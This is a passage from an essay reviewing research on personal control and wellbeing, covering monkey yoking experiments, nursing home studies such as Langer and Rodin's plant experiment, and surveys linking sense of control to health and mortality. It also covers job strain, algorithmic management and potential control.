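Neither result shows whether control calmed the rats or free food frightened them. To find out, an experimenter needs another group with an ordinary upbringing. Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, included one. They raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in groups of four, starting in the second month of life. Two groups could work devices that delivered food, water and treats. Two yoked groups had devices that did nothing, and were fed whenever a monkey in a group with control successfully worked a device. The last group lived in a standard laboratory cage, without the devices or the variety of treats.

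Testing began when the monkeys were about six months old. The monkeys with control were less afraid of a mechanical toy robot than the yoked monkeys and explored a playroom more. When the experimenters separated the monkeys from their companions, those with control coped better than the yoked monkeys only if they could do something about the separation.

On most measures, the yoked monkeys were no different from those in the standard cage. Mineka and colleagues concluded that control had helped the first monkeys and that free treats had probably not harmed the yoked ones. This is the most informative result on the question, but the yoked monkeys also had a more varied supply of treats than those in the standard cage. If variety was good for them and lack of control was bad, the two effects could have cancelled out. The study also had only two groups with control and two without, and monkeys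 that live together influence each other.

A later experiment found a narrower benefit of control. Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006), in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, let some of 12 infant monkeys earn treats with a lever for 12 weeks, while others received a treat whenever a monkey with a lever earned one. Both groups normally had the same levels of the stress hormone cortisol. In an unfamiliar place, the monkeys that had earned their treats were more active and had a smaller cortisol response when they were alone, but not when they had companions.

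Brunelli, Blake and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of a mechanical response-contingent surrogate on the development of behaviors*, found no benefit from control. They gave six infant monkeys a woolly artificial mother that produced a heartbeat when the infant pushed a button and a recorded monkey call when it sucked a dummy. Six others had one that looked the same but did neither. The two groups did not differ, and both clung less to their cage-mates and explored more than ten infants raised without an artificial mother. So a comforting object did some good even when it didn't respond to the infant. But the study might have missed a benefit of control, because the observers watched the monkeys only in the incubators and cages where they lived, and Roma and colleagues' monkeys showed a benefit only when alone in a strange place.

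The monkey experiments give little reason to think that treats given regardless of effort make young animals more fearful. They do suggest that an animal with no chance to influence good things may grow up less bold than it could have been. That is a real loss, though its size in people is unknown. All these infants lived in laboratories without their mothers, and a working lever may have been one of the few things they could affect. A child who can make a parent laugh already gets plenty of practice at influencing good things.

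### Mood

We can learn almost nothing about mood from the animal experiments, because fear of a toy robot is a poor measure of a monkey's happiness and pecking is an even worse measure of mood. Benson and Kennelly's null result concerned students' performance rather than their mood.

The theories don't predict that rewards that come regardless of effort will make people sad. In the 1978 version of helplessness theory, sadness comes from expecting bad events or losses, and someone who keeps getting what they want expects neither. This fits everyday experience, since people enjoy sunny days even though they can't control the weather.

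Gifts from a provider may differ from good weather because they can make people feel obliged, which can provoke reactance. People may also enjoy a reward less if they did nothing to get it. Stroebel's monkeys became distressed after they lost their lever, which is better evidence about losing control than about receiving good things without effort.

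## Do residents of institutions do better with more control, and what happens when it is withdrawn?

Nursing home residents get meals, medicine and clean sheets whatever they do, so they are a better guide to life under a custodian than pigeons or infant monkeys. The comparison is imperfect because residents are old and often ill. In the 1970s, American psychologists began giving some residents a little more control, or telling them they already had it, to see whether they would do better.

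### The plant and the film

Langer and Rodin suspected that many residents were frail partly because they had almost no decisions to make. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* calls their surroundings a "virtually decision-free environment". If Langer and Rodin were right, giving residents decisions to make might reverse some of the damage.

They worked at Arden House, a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, and picked two floors whose residents had similar health and backgrounds. They left out anyone who was bedridden or could not communicate, which left 91 people. Then they randomly assigned a treatment to each floor, and the home's administrator held a meeting in each floor's lounge.

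| | Fourth floor (47 residents) | Second floor (44 residents) |
|---|---|---|
| The speech | Residents are responsible for themselves | Staff are responsible for the residents |
| Rooms | Residents should decide how to arrange them | Staff have tried to make them nice |
| Plant | Residents chose whether to have one, picked it and looked after it | A nurse handed each resident one, and nurses watered it |
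| Film | Residents chose which of two nights to go, if they went at all | Staff would tell residents which night to go |

The administrator told residents on the fourth floor that many of them didn't realise how much influence they had over their lives in the home. So the speech was partly an attempt to raise perceived control without changing objective control. The decisions about the plant and the film were real, but small. Three days later the administrator repeated part of the message to residents individually.

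An interviewer questioned residents a week before the speeches and again three weeks after. Nurses rated how happy, alert, sociable and active the residents were. Langer and Rodin also counted how many residents went to the film and how many entered a competition to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar.

The fourth floor did better on most of these. In the figures listed in the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, average happiness rose there from 6.31 to 6.65 and fell on the second floor from 5.99 to 5.84. The half-point difference between these changes was statistically significant, but it was based on only 45 people's answers. The floors differed far more in the nurses' ratings, which implied that 93% of the fourth-floor residents had improved overall, compared with 21% on the second floor. Ten people from the fourth floor entered the jelly bean competition,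 and only one from the second.

The result from the competition is the most convincing of these, because it did not depend on anyone judging mood. The nurses did not know what Langer and Rodin expected to find, but each floor had its own nurses, and those on the second floor almost certainly noticed that they were watering the plants.

Langer and Rodin also asked residents how much control they had. A fifth of them did not understand the question, and the answers showed no clear difference between the two floors. The best-known experiment on perceived control therefore did not show that it had increased residents' sense of control. Something on the fourth floor apparently made people livelier, and a feeling of control is a plausible explanation, but the speech, the plant, the film and the administrator's attention were introduced together, so their effects cannot be separated.

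The second floor's decline is also puzzling. The nurses rated 71% of its residents as more debilitated after three weeks, and even very old people don't usually decline that fast. Perhaps hearing that the staff would take care of everything made them worse, in which case the experiment shows the harm of taking responsibility away more than the benefit of giving it. Or perhaps the ratings were unreliable. Langer and Rodin had no floor that heard neither speech, so they could not tell which.

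### Bird feeders

Banziger and Roush added the missing group in an experiment with 40 residents of an Ohio nursing home, described in the World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*. The head administrator told one group to care for themselves and make their own decisions, and put them in charge of a bird feeder outside their window. Their main duty was to tell the staff when the food ran low. The administrator told a second group "your happiness is our responsibility", and told a third group nothing.

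The residents rated their own happiness on a seven-point scale two weeks before and three weeks after. Staff rated it too, on a ten-point scale.

| | Own rating, before and after | Staff rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility speech and bird feeder | 4.07, 5.42 | 5.86, 7.43 |
| Dependency speech | 3.61, 3.69 | 4.92, 5.84 |
| No speech | 3.83, 3.67 | 4.50, 6.25 |

The residents with the feeders reported becoming much happier, while the others reported hardly any change. The dependency speech did no visible harm, which suggests that the responsibility speech or the feeder helped.

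The staff ratings, however, rose by 1.75 points among residents who had heard nothing, slightly more than among those with feeders. Evidently, staff either saw residents improve for reasons unrelated to the experiment or rated them more generously the second time. This is a reason to be careful with the nurses' ratings from Connecticut too.

Only the responsibility group got feeders, so the residents' own ratings may reflect their enjoyment of the birds rather than the effect of responsibility. A fair test would put a feeder outside every window and let only some residents look after it, much as both floors at Arden House had plants.

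### Did the plant keep people alive?

Rodin and Langer went back to Arden House after 18 months. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents as happier, more active and more sociable. But the experiment became famous for the difference in deaths. Seven of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30%). In the 18 months before the experiment, the death rate for the whole home had been 25%.

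Whether the gap could be luck depends on how it compares with the gaps that luck usually produces. The usual test divides the difference between the two death rates by its standard error, and it works out like this:

1. The death rates were 7/47 = 0.149 and 13/44 = 0.295, a difference of 0.147 before rounding.
2. Across both floors, 20 of 91 residents died, a rate of 0.22.
3. If both floors really had that rate, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/47 + 1/44)) = 0.087.
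4. So z = 0.147 / 0.087 = 1.69.

Rodin and Langer originally reported a z of 3.14. Luck would produce a gap that large only about once in 600 experiments. In a 1978 correction, which Hall quotes in *Hotels and houseplants*, they changed z to 1.73, called the result "only marginally significant" and asked for a more cautious interpretation. (Using the rounded rates, 15% and 30%, in the sum above gives 1.73.) Luck would produce a gap of that size about once in 12 experiments, or about once in eight according to an exact test, which suits small counts better. If three of the second floor's deaths had happened on the fourth floor instead, the two death rates would have been almost equal.

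Few readers noticed. Hall reports that other works have cited the follow-up over 900 times and the correction perhaps only three times.

Even the corrected figure is too favourable, because the test treats the residents as if each had been randomly assigned separately. Only the choice of which floor heard which speech was random. Hall suggests that fitter people may live higher up because they can manage the stairs, or that one floor might have had better staff or more sun. If the fourth floor was going to have fewer deaths anyway, a coin toss would still have given it the responsibility speech half the time.

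Even a small difference between floors would weaken the result. If floors accounted for only 2% of the variation in who died, 91 residents on two floors would provide about as much information as 48 residents assigned individually, and z would fall to about 1.2. With only one floor per treatment, we can't tell whether the true figure was zero, 2% or 10%. Langer and Rodin chose floors with similar residents, which helps, but they could not match the floors on everything.

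Coyne, a psychologist who has long criticised the study, says it would not have "much credibility today". Hall goes further and concludes that there was no effect on deaths, which does not follow from a z of 1.73. If we ignore the problem with floors, the counts are compatible with anything from a slightly higher death rate on the fourth floor to one over 30 percentage points lower. The experiment was too small to show whether responsibility kept anyone alive, and larger surveys of control and mortality are a better source of evidence.

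The correction applied only to the deaths, so the nurses' later ratings still favour the fourth floor. The deaths probably didn't create that difference, because if the frailest people on the second floor had died, its survivors should have looked healthier. But these ratings again compared one floor with another.

### Students who came to visit

In *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged*, Schulz (1976) avoided the problem with floors by assigning residents individually. He also tested whether control itself matters, or only the predictability that usually comes with it. He divided 40 people in a North Carolina retirement home into four groups of ten, and university students visited three of the groups for about two months.

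| Group | Students visited | Residents knew when | Residents decided when and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random | Yes | No | No |
| No visits | No | No | No |

Schulz gave the informed and random groups about as many visits as the choosers asked for, and of the same length. This is the yoked design again, with a pleasant event in place of a shock and an extra group to separate control from prediction. Each row of the table removes one thing the row above had. If choosing has a benefit of its own, the choosers should do better than the informed group. If choosing helps only because it lets people know when a visit will come, the two groups should do equally well, and both should do better than the random group.

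Schulz found the second pattern. Residents who chose their visits and those who were told about them in advance were healthier, more active and in better spirits than the other two groups, and did not differ reliably from each other. Residents whose visitors came unannounced did no better than those who had no visitors.

This suggests that residents benefited from having something to look forward to, and that being told the time did as much good as choosing it. If so, a home could get the benefit by putting up a timetable. The same explanation could apply to the Connecticut results, but less convincingly, because the residents there who were told which night to see the film also knew when it was.

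But with only ten people in each group, the choosers' average would have had to be nearly a whole standard deviation higher than the informed group's for the difference to count as significant. That is a large effect for psychology, so Schulz could easily have missed a moderate benefit of choosing. The experiment does show that predictability can help a good deal without control, at least when the event is a friendly visit. Being able to send a visitor away might matter more if some visitors were unpleasant.

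### After the visits stopped

The students stopped visiting when the experiment ended. In *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*, Schulz and Hanusa (1978) followed up with the residents 24, 30 and 42 months later, using ratings of their health and zest for life. The two groups that had benefited from the visits had lost their gains and declined steeply, while the random and no-visit groups had stayed much the same.

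The informed group also declined, although its members had never controlled the visits. They had lost visitors whom they had learned to expect. This weakens the common reading of the result as evidence that being given control and then losing it hurts people. That reading would fit Wortman and Brehm's view that people who expect control suffer most when they lose it, and the result resembles what happened to Stroebel's monkeys.

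The loss of company alone doesn't explain the decline either, because the random group also lost its visitors and remained stable, though it had gained nothing from the visits. The most natural reading is that the residents who declined had lost something they had come to rely on, and that it made little difference whether they had controlled it.

Luck may explain part of the decline. In a group of ten, two or three people having a good month can raise the average noticeably. The groups that look best at the end of an experiment are likely to include some people having a good month, so their averages will tend to fall afterwards whatever the experimenter does. No group had more than ten people, and their average age was over 80 at the start, so deaths and serious illness would have strongly affected any average three and a half years later.

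Schulz and Hanusa also discussed whether it is ethical to start such a programme for people who may depend on it and then end it. The question matters whatever the statistical results, because a lonely 85-year-old who has had a student visitor every week for two months will probably mind when the visits stop.

### Why one benefit lasted and the other did not

Schulz and Hanusa thought the difference came from what the residents had learned about themselves. The administrator at Arden House told residents that they were capable of running their own lives. In the terms of the 1978 helplessness theory, that capability is an internal and stable cause, and the residents could go on believing in it after the psychologists left. Schulz's residents heard no such message and could reasonably credit their better mood to the students, who then left.

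This is a sensible explanation, but neither experiment tested it. Testing it would require giving some residents only the visits and others the visits and a speech about their own abilities, then stopping the visits for everyone.

A simpler difference is that the residents of Arden House kept their plants and could still rearrange their rooms and complain to the administrator. In North Carolina the visits were the whole benefit, and they stopped. On this view the results don't conflict, because only the North Carolina residents lost what they had been given. The timing also differed. Rodin and Langer followed up after 18 months, while Schulz and Hanusa first followed up 24 months after the visits ended, and the gains at Arden House might also have vanished by then.

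The staff could also have sustained the effect. A nurse who has heard the administrator tell residents to make their own decisions may start asking them what they want. Residents who become livelier may also get more conversation, which makes them livelier still. Students who visit for two months don't create such habits among the staff.

There may also have been no lasting benefit. If the fourth floor was always a slightly better place to live, its residents would have continued to do better anyway. The evidence is too thin to choose between these explanations, but the one that requires the fewest assumptions is that how residents fared depended on whether they kept or lost what they had been given.

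### Staff who reward dependence

Margret Baltes, a psychologist who worked in Germany and the United States, spent many years with her colleagues observing nursing homes and recording what residents did and what the people around them did next. In *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age*, Baltes (1996) reports that staff usually helped when residents waited for help with dressing, washing or eating, but mostly took no notice when residents did these things themselves.

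The staff had many people to dress before breakfast, and it is quicker to button someone's shirt than to watch them do it. They were not being unkind. But for many residents those few minutes with staff were much of the day's company, and they got them by needing help.

Baltes distinguished this from learned helplessness, because a resident who waits for help has found something that works. Suppose, using invented figures, that a nurse stops to talk on 80% of the mornings when a woman waits to be dressed and on 10% of the mornings when she dresses herself. Dressing herself then has a ΔP of 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 for the nurse's company. The woman has a lot of control over whether she gets company, and she uses it by waiting to be dressed.

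So passivity in an institution may be a way for people to exercise the control they have, rather than a sign that they feel they have none. An observer who saw only that the woman had stopped dressing herself would call her helpless, and might give her a talk about responsibility when the real problem was what happened after she dressed herself.

Over time, a resident who is helped with a task may also lose the ability to do it. In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients*, Avorn and Langer (1982) had residents practise a simple jigsaw puzzle, some with hands-on help and others with only encouragement. Those who had been helped later did worse at the puzzle. The experiment tested only one small skill, but it shows the same pattern with random assignment.

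*Maintenance and Rehabilitation of Independence in Old Age* (Baltes, Neumann and Zank, 1994) describes training nursing home staff to support residents when they did things for themselves. After the training, staff gave this support more often, and the residents became more independent. The residents already had the ability, but needed the people around them to respond differently.

### Later trials

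Most later experiments on choice in nursing homes have been small, and the results are mixed. In *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents heard a speech about control and responsibility and got real opportunities to exercise both, while 14 others heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The first group scored higher on perceived competence and self-esteem. This is encouraging, but those residents had been told that they were in charge, and they may largely have been repeating that message when they rated their own competence.

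*The effects of a control-enhancing intervention for nursing home residents* (2009) studied the plant intervention again. It compared ten residents who could choose to look after a plant with ten who had ordinary care, and tested whether the benefit depended on residents' cognitive abilities or their locus of control. Cognitive ability could matter because a decision is little use to someone who can't remember making it, but a sample of 20 is too small to answer either question.

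Savell (1988), in *Leisure, Perceptions of Control, and Well-Being*, found no significant differences on any measure between five groups of residents in two homes. One group could choose whether to attend a daily leisure programme, one could choose among four activities once there, one had both choices, one had neither, and one only filled in the questionnaires. *Leisure, Perceptions of Control and Well-Being*, a journal article with the same title, reports 43 residents, eight or nine in each group, so only a very large effect would have shown up.

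Savell's result may have another explanation. The four activities were meant to be equally interesting, so it hardly mattered which one a resident chose. Langlois and colleagues' students got no sense of control from picking between envelopes they knew to be identical. Savell's residents had a somewhat better choice, but perhaps not one worth caring about.

The Eden Alternative is a more ambitious programme that changes a whole nursing home. It brings in plants, animals and visiting children, and moves decisions closer to the residents and the staff who look after them. AAPC, an organisation for medical billing staff, reported on a comparison of an Eden home with an ordinary one run by the same company. After a year there was no improvement in immune function, daily functioning, cognition or survival. More of the Eden home's residents had fallen, had trouble with nutrition or took sleeping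 drugs, and more of its staff had left or been dismissed.

The researchers thought a year might be too short, and what they saw in the home seemed positive for both residents and staff. The comparison also has the Arden House problem on a larger scale, because with only one home of each kind, nobody can tell whether the falls were related to Eden or whether that home had frailer residents.

Larger trials avoid this by assigning many homes at random, but they don't test choice by itself. One of the best, reported in *Impact of person-centred care training and person-centred activities* (Ballard and colleagues, 2018), included 847 people with dementia in 69 British nursing homes. In half the homes, staff learned to plan care around what each resident liked and wanted. They also spent more time with residents and reviewed their antipsychotic drugs. After nine months, residents in those homes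 had a better quality of life and were less agitated than residents in the other homes, though the effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

That is believable evidence that residents do better when staff pay attention to what they want, but not that they do better when they make the decisions themselves. A nurse who knows that a man likes jazz and puts some on has given him something good without giving him control. The same goes for the extra company, which may have mattered most.

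One study of a British care home tested something closer to collective control. The residents were about to move into a new building, and some of them helped decide how to decorate its shared rooms. Four months after the move, they reported better wellbeing than those who had no say, felt closer to staff and other residents, and used the shared rooms more. They had made most of the decisions by then, so the benefit did not depend on continuing to make them. It may have come from working together, or from having a lounge they liked. Their control was still limited to furnishings, and none of these experiments let residents decide who ran the home, what it charged or when they could leave.

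## Do people who feel in control live better and longer?

Too few people died at Arden House to show whether feeling in control helps people live longer. Surveys have since followed tens of thousands of people for years, and most have found that people who feel in control are happier, healthier and less likely to die during the study. But the surveys only observed people, so feeling in control may have helped them, or healthy and prosperous people may feel more in control.

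### Asking people who runs their lives

Julian Rotter published the best-known locus of control questionnaire in 1966. It has 23 scored pairs of statements, and people pick the one in each pair they agree with more. In one pair, they choose whether people's misfortunes come from bad luck or from their own mistakes. In another, they choose whether ordinary citizens can influence the government or a few powerful people run the world. Each external answer, meaning one that attributes events to forces such as luck or powerful people, adds a point.

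This scoring doesn't distinguish a gambler who puts everything down to luck from a conscript who thinks his officers decide everything. In the early 1970s Hanna Levenson separated the two by using different scales for belief in chance, in powerful others and in one's own influence. People under a custodian would have good reason to score high on the powerful others scale, but not on the chance scale.

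Rotter also assumed that people control whatever comes from inside them. Lachman, Neupert and Agrigoroaei (2011) object in *The Relevance of Control Beliefs for Health and Aging* that genes are internal but people don't control them.

Neupert and Bellingtier (2020), in *Control and cognition*, distinguish locus of control from self-efficacy, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the belief that one can do a particular thing. A woman who is sure she can exercise every day but thinks that exercise does nothing to slow ageing has high self-efficacy and little reason to exercise.

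Many recent surveys combine the two kinds of belief into a single "sense of control". They measure mastery with statements like "I can do just about anything I really set my mind to", and constraints with statements like "Other people determine most of what I can and cannot do". The second statement would be largely true for people living under a custodian. Lachman and colleagues report that older people on average keep their sense of mastery but become more aware of constraints.

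### Income

In 1998 Margie Lachman and Suzanne Weaver analysed three national surveys of 1,014, 1,195 and 3,485 Americans aged 25 to 75. Those with lower incomes felt less in control and had worse health. At every level of income, people who felt more in control were healthier, more satisfied with life and less depressed. Among the poorest, those with a strong sense of control had about the same health and wellbeing as people with higher incomes.

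This could mean that a sense of control protects poor people from the effects of poverty. But the surveys measured control and health at the same time, and poor people in good health have more reason to feel in control than those who are ill.

Social position also seems to affect how much control people feel they have. *Effect of social class on personal control beliefs* (John, 2023) found that people of higher social class felt more in control across 60 countries, and that experimenters could raise or lower people's sense of control by making them feel higher or lower in class. Richer people probably also have more actual control, since money lets them move house or leave a bad job, so the survey answers may partly reflect real circumstances.

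### Length of life

The newest large study of deaths, *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), followed 22,793 Americans, nearly all middle-aged or older, for up to 12 years. During that time, 5,027 of them died. At any given time, the quarter with the strongest sense of control had a 21% lower risk of dying than the quarter with the weakest (a hazard ratio of 0.79). The two middle quarters had ratios of 0.91 and 0.83, so the risk fell steadily as sense of control rose.

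Li and colleagues adjusted for health, education, smoking and other factors, but they don't list age among the adjustments for this comparison. This matters because very old people feel less in control and are more likely to die. The link also appeared when they analysed age groups separately, but its estimated size of 21% is doubtful.

Kozela, Pająk and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of perceived control on all-cause and cardiovascular disease mortality*, followed 27,249 people in Czech towns, Kraków in Poland and Novosibirsk in Russia for about seven years. The table gives the hazard ratio for the fifth who felt least in control compared with the fifth who felt most. A ratio of 2 means twice the risk of death.

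| | Adjusted for age | Also for education, marriage, work and past illness | Also for smoking, drinking, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech and Polish men | 2.65 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| Czech and Polish women | 2.75 | 2.23 | 1.63 |
| Russian men | 1.35 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Russian women | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.29 |

The Czech and Polish figures shrink a lot with each adjustment but remain substantial. In Russia, the final figures for both men and women are compatible with no link. Kozela and colleagues suggest that Russians may understand control differently. Perhaps Russians' own efforts also made less difference to their health, but the study did not measure that.

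*Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67* found that people who felt more in control were less likely to die over 11 years. But low control did not explain why poorer people in the study died sooner.

### What happens when researchers adjust for health

Turiano, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Perceived Control Reduces Mortality Risk at Low, Not High, Education Levels*, followed 6,135 Americans for 14 years, during which 570 died. In the initial analysis, each standard deviation increase in perceived control was associated with a 13% lower risk of death. But the benefit seemed limited to people with less education. Among college graduates, those who felt in control lived no longer than those who did not, and the same was true among wealthier people.

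Turiano and colleagues then adjusted for health, smoking, drinking and depressed mood. They report that the difference between education levels remained. But their figures imply that the benefit of control almost disappeared for people with less education. Before the adjustment, the hazard ratio for control was 0.90 at average education, and it was multiplied by 1.12 for each standard deviation of extra education. Afterwards, the figures were 1.07 and 1.08. The hazard ratio for someone one standard deviation below average education therefore rose from 0.80 (0.90 / 1.12) to 0.99 (1.07 / 1.08).

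| Education | Hazard ratio for extra control, before adjusting for health | After |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| One standard deviation above average | 1.01 | 1.16 |

Once the researchers took health and habits into account, feeling in control made almost no difference to survival among people with moderately low education. The ratios above 1 aren't evidence that control is harmful, because the figure at average education could easily be due to chance.

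The adjustment removed a false effect if good health makes people feel in control, but a real one if feeling in control helps people live longer by leading them to smoke less and stay fitter. Turiano and colleagues measured control and health at the same time, so they could not tell which came first.

### Does illness lower the sense of control?

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering the canvas of life*, tested 59 possible causes of changes in the sense of control. They used three surveys of 13,771 older Americans, taken four years apart, and adjusted for earlier control, income, personality and many other factors. People whose view of their own health worsened, who became physically limited or who began to sleep badly felt less in control four years later. So did people who became less cheerful or lost their sense of purpose.

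These effects were small. Becoming physically limited lowered the sense of control by about 0.09 standard deviations. Getting cancer, heart disease or diabetes made no clear difference. People seem to feel less in control when they can't do things, rather than when they get a diagnosis.

Even so, illness could account for some of the link with mortality, since it may also make people feel less in control. For *Awareness of Aging Mediates the Relationship Between Health and Control Beliefs*, Zhang and Neupert (2020) asked 116 older people to keep a diary for nine days. Those with more physical symptoms noticed more losses from ageing and felt less in control.

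In a ten-year survey that Lachman and colleagues describe, people who were agreeable and not prone to worry were more likely to keep or increase their sense of control. Such people might have had better health and closer friends however much control they felt.

### Following the same people as they change

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing the same person at different times. A woman's genes and upbringing don't change between Monday and Tuesday, so they can't explain why she feels better on Tuesday.

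*Characterizing Perceived Control Over Daily Stress* (Cerino, Mogle and colleagues, 2021) reports telephone interviews with 1,047 adults on eight evenings in a row, repeated about nine years later. People were in a better mood on days when they felt more control over that day's stress. This is good evidence that a person's mood and feeling of control go together from day to day, but the day's events could explain both. A late train is harder to control than a messy kitchen, and may also be more annoying. A bad mood may also make people feel less in control.

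Changes over years are a better test if the change in control comes before the outcomes. *The positive influence of sense of control* (2021) followed 12,998 older Americans after their sense of control had risen or fallen over four years. A rise was associated with some later benefits, but it made no clear difference to diabetes, high blood pressure, heart disease, cancer or arthritis, or to whether people smoked. This counts against the idea that a sense of control improves every aspect of health.

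Li and colleagues found much larger differences. Compared with people whose sense-of-control score stayed the same during the study, those whose score fell had a hazard ratio for death of 1.81, and those whose score rose had a ratio of 0.58. These results don't confirm a causal link, although Li and colleagues say they do. The last score of someone who died often came from their final years, when illness would have reduced both their sense of control and their chance of survival. The group whose score fell contained 84% of all the deaths.

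The stability of a person's sense of control may matter as well as its strength. Lachman and colleagues describe a study that asked older people about their sense of control every week for seven months. The amount of fluctuation in their answers predicted deaths over the next five years better than their average answer did. The fluctuation could itself be an early sign of failing health, which can bring good weeks and bad weeks.

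### Control at work

Jobs offer another kind of evidence, because researchers can learn something about how much control a job allows without relying only on how the worker feels. The best-known examples are the Whitehall studies of British civil servants. Lachman and colleagues report that civil servants with less say over their work had poorer health and higher levels of fibrinogen, a clotting protein linked to a higher risk of heart disease. But the Whitehall results listed in *Job strain and effort–reward imbalance as risk factors for type 2 diabetes* showed no clear link between job control and diabetes.

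Most later studies measured job strain, the combination of high demands and low control. According to *Chronic Occupational Stress and Immune–Inflammatory Dysregulation*, an analysis of 197,473 people in 13 European studies found that those who reported job strain had a 23% higher risk of coronary heart disease. The link remained after researchers left out the first five years of follow-up, when hidden illness might have made work feel harder.

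Rugulies, Framke and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, used the job, age and sex of 1.66 million employees to estimate how likely each was to have job strain, instead of asking them. They based the estimates on a survey of 10,749 Danish workers. The half with the higher estimated likelihood of strain had a 16% higher risk of heart disease, or 10% higher after adjustment for household income.

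Five years of strain carried no more risk of the disease than one or two. People who moved out of a strained job had a 20% higher risk the following year than people who had never been in one, the same increase as for people who had just moved into one. Illness may have forced some people to change jobs, and a year may be too short for arteries to recover. But these results make it harder to blame strain alone, because if strain caused the disease, we would expect more years of it to do more harm and relief from it to help.

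Job strain also doesn't isolate control, because it combines low control with high demands. A nurse with too many patients and no say over her shifts has both. People kept by a superintelligence would have low control but hardly any demands, so these studies are a poor guide to their heart health.

### Working with AI

AI can reduce workers' control over their jobs. Some employers use software to assign tasks and monitor staff, which researchers call algorithmic management. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that this kind of management tends to go with more surveillance, harder work, less autonomy and lower job satisfaction. People also feel they have lower status under an algorithm than under a human manager.

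Control over technology may reduce the stress of being managed by algorithms. In *The moderating role of techno-related control*, a survey of sport science professionals, algorithmic management was associated with more stress about technology, but the association was weaker among those with more control over the technology. This difference was modest, explaining about 2% of the variation in stress.

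*The New Social Image* (2026), an experiment with about 50 people, is closer to the question of what a very capable AI would do. Participants judged imaginary workplaces where the AI varied in competence and in how much it acted on its own initiative. They expected workers to be less satisfied with an AI that took more initiative, but only if it was also highly competent. An AI that acts first and does the job well leaves a worker little to decide. Still, these were guesses about imaginary jobs, and people might get used to such an AI or come to dislike it more.

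There is little other evidence about whether people or machines should decide. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on work with AI and similar technology, and only 14 had direct evidence on how decisions are divided between people and machines.

### Is an external locus of control worse in some cultures?

People in different countries give very different answers about control. Lachman and colleagues cite a 2002 poll of 38,000 people in 44 countries, which asked whether forces outside people's control largely determine success in life. About 65% of Americans disagreed, compared with half of Japanese people and about 10% of Bangladeshis. Differences in wealth, opportunity, religion and values may explain some of this.

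*Cultural meaning of perceived control* (Cheng, Cheung and colleagues, 2013) combined 152 samples, totaling 33,224 adults from 18 cultural regions, to test whether an external locus of control goes with distress everywhere. Overall, an external locus had a correlation of 0.30 with both depression and anxiety, which means that locus of control accounts for about 9% of the variation in symptoms.

For anxiety, the correlation was 0.32 in individualist societies and 0.20 in collectivist ones, though the collectivist figure came from only eight samples. Cheng and colleagues think the correlation is weaker in collectivist societies because people there care less about achieving personal goals, so they mind less if other people or circumstances decide things. For depression, individualism made no separate difference.

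So culture may soften the anxiety that goes with external beliefs, but there is no good evidence that it removes the link with depression. People in collectivist societies may still want control, but as a group. Lachman and colleagues mention a study in which Japanese men were more optimistic about influencing a chance event together, while American men were more optimistic about influencing it alone. If so, people in collectivist societies might take no comfort from the rest of their group being powerless too.

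### When people are right that they have little control

Two men may both agree in a survey that others determine what they can do, one because he is a pessimist with plenty of choices and the other because he has a controlling employer and no savings. They get the same score, although they might need quite different help.

If a sense of control improves health mainly by changing what people do, it should help only where those actions can affect their health. Lachman and colleagues describe an exercise programme for inactive older people with disabilities. Participants with stronger control beliefs trained harder and were more likely to be exercising 9 to 12 months after the programme ended. They were right that exercise was worth the effort. The same confidence would do nothing for the health of someone who could not use their legs and had control over nothing except an exercise bike.

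A strong sense of control can even accompany worse outcomes. In another study that Lachman and colleagues cite, recent widows who felt more control over the support they received adjusted less well over the first four months. Nobody knows whether this would have lasted, but it fits a suggestion they quote from the sociologist Orville Brim, that it can be wise to "shuck off responsibility" for things one can't affect.

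The surveys are also hard to apply to a whole population that has lost control, because they compare people who feel more in control with others in the same society who feel less so. Someone with a low score in Kraków or Ohio lives among people who can change jobs, sue their landlord and vote out the government, so their helplessness is at least partly personal. The surveys can't show how much of the distress would remain if everyone were equally powerless.

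## Does control help if it is never used?

Most tenants never sue their landlord, and many people stay in one job for decades. Knowing that they could sue or quit may help them feel in control. Psychologists use the term "potential control" for control that someone has but doesn't use.

ΔP is as high for potential control as for control that is used. If pressing a button always stops a noise that would otherwise continue, ΔP is 1 − 0 = 1, even if nobody ever presses it. But people who never press the button never see it work, so any comfort they get from it depends on believing it would work.

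### The button that almost nobody pressed

David Glass and Jerome Singer reported the best-known experiments on potential control in 1972. Perlmuter and Monty (1978), in *The Importance of Perceived Control*, describe one of them:

1. Two groups of volunteers sat through the same unpleasant noise, which came in loud, unpredictable bursts.
2. One group had a button that, according to the experimenter, would end the noise. He encouraged them not to press it, because he was measuring how their bodies adapted.
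3. The other group had no button.
4. After the noise, both groups tried to solve some puzzles, several of which had no solution, and then proofread a text.

The experimenters presented the button as real, and almost nobody pressed it. Even so, people with the button went on to make more attempts at the puzzles and proofread better than people without it.

The proofreading result is more convincing, because giving up early on an unsolvable puzzle is hardly a failing. Both groups' bodies adapted to the noise equally well, so the button doesn't seem to have made the noise physically easier to bear, and its benefit appeared only afterwards. Even people without a button don't very reliably show aftereffects from noise. In *The Effects of Noise on Performance*, a review for the US Army, Suter (1989) concluded only that noise "can sometimes" have aftereffects, most commonly making people less tolerant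 of frustration.

### Knowing that the worst can be avoided

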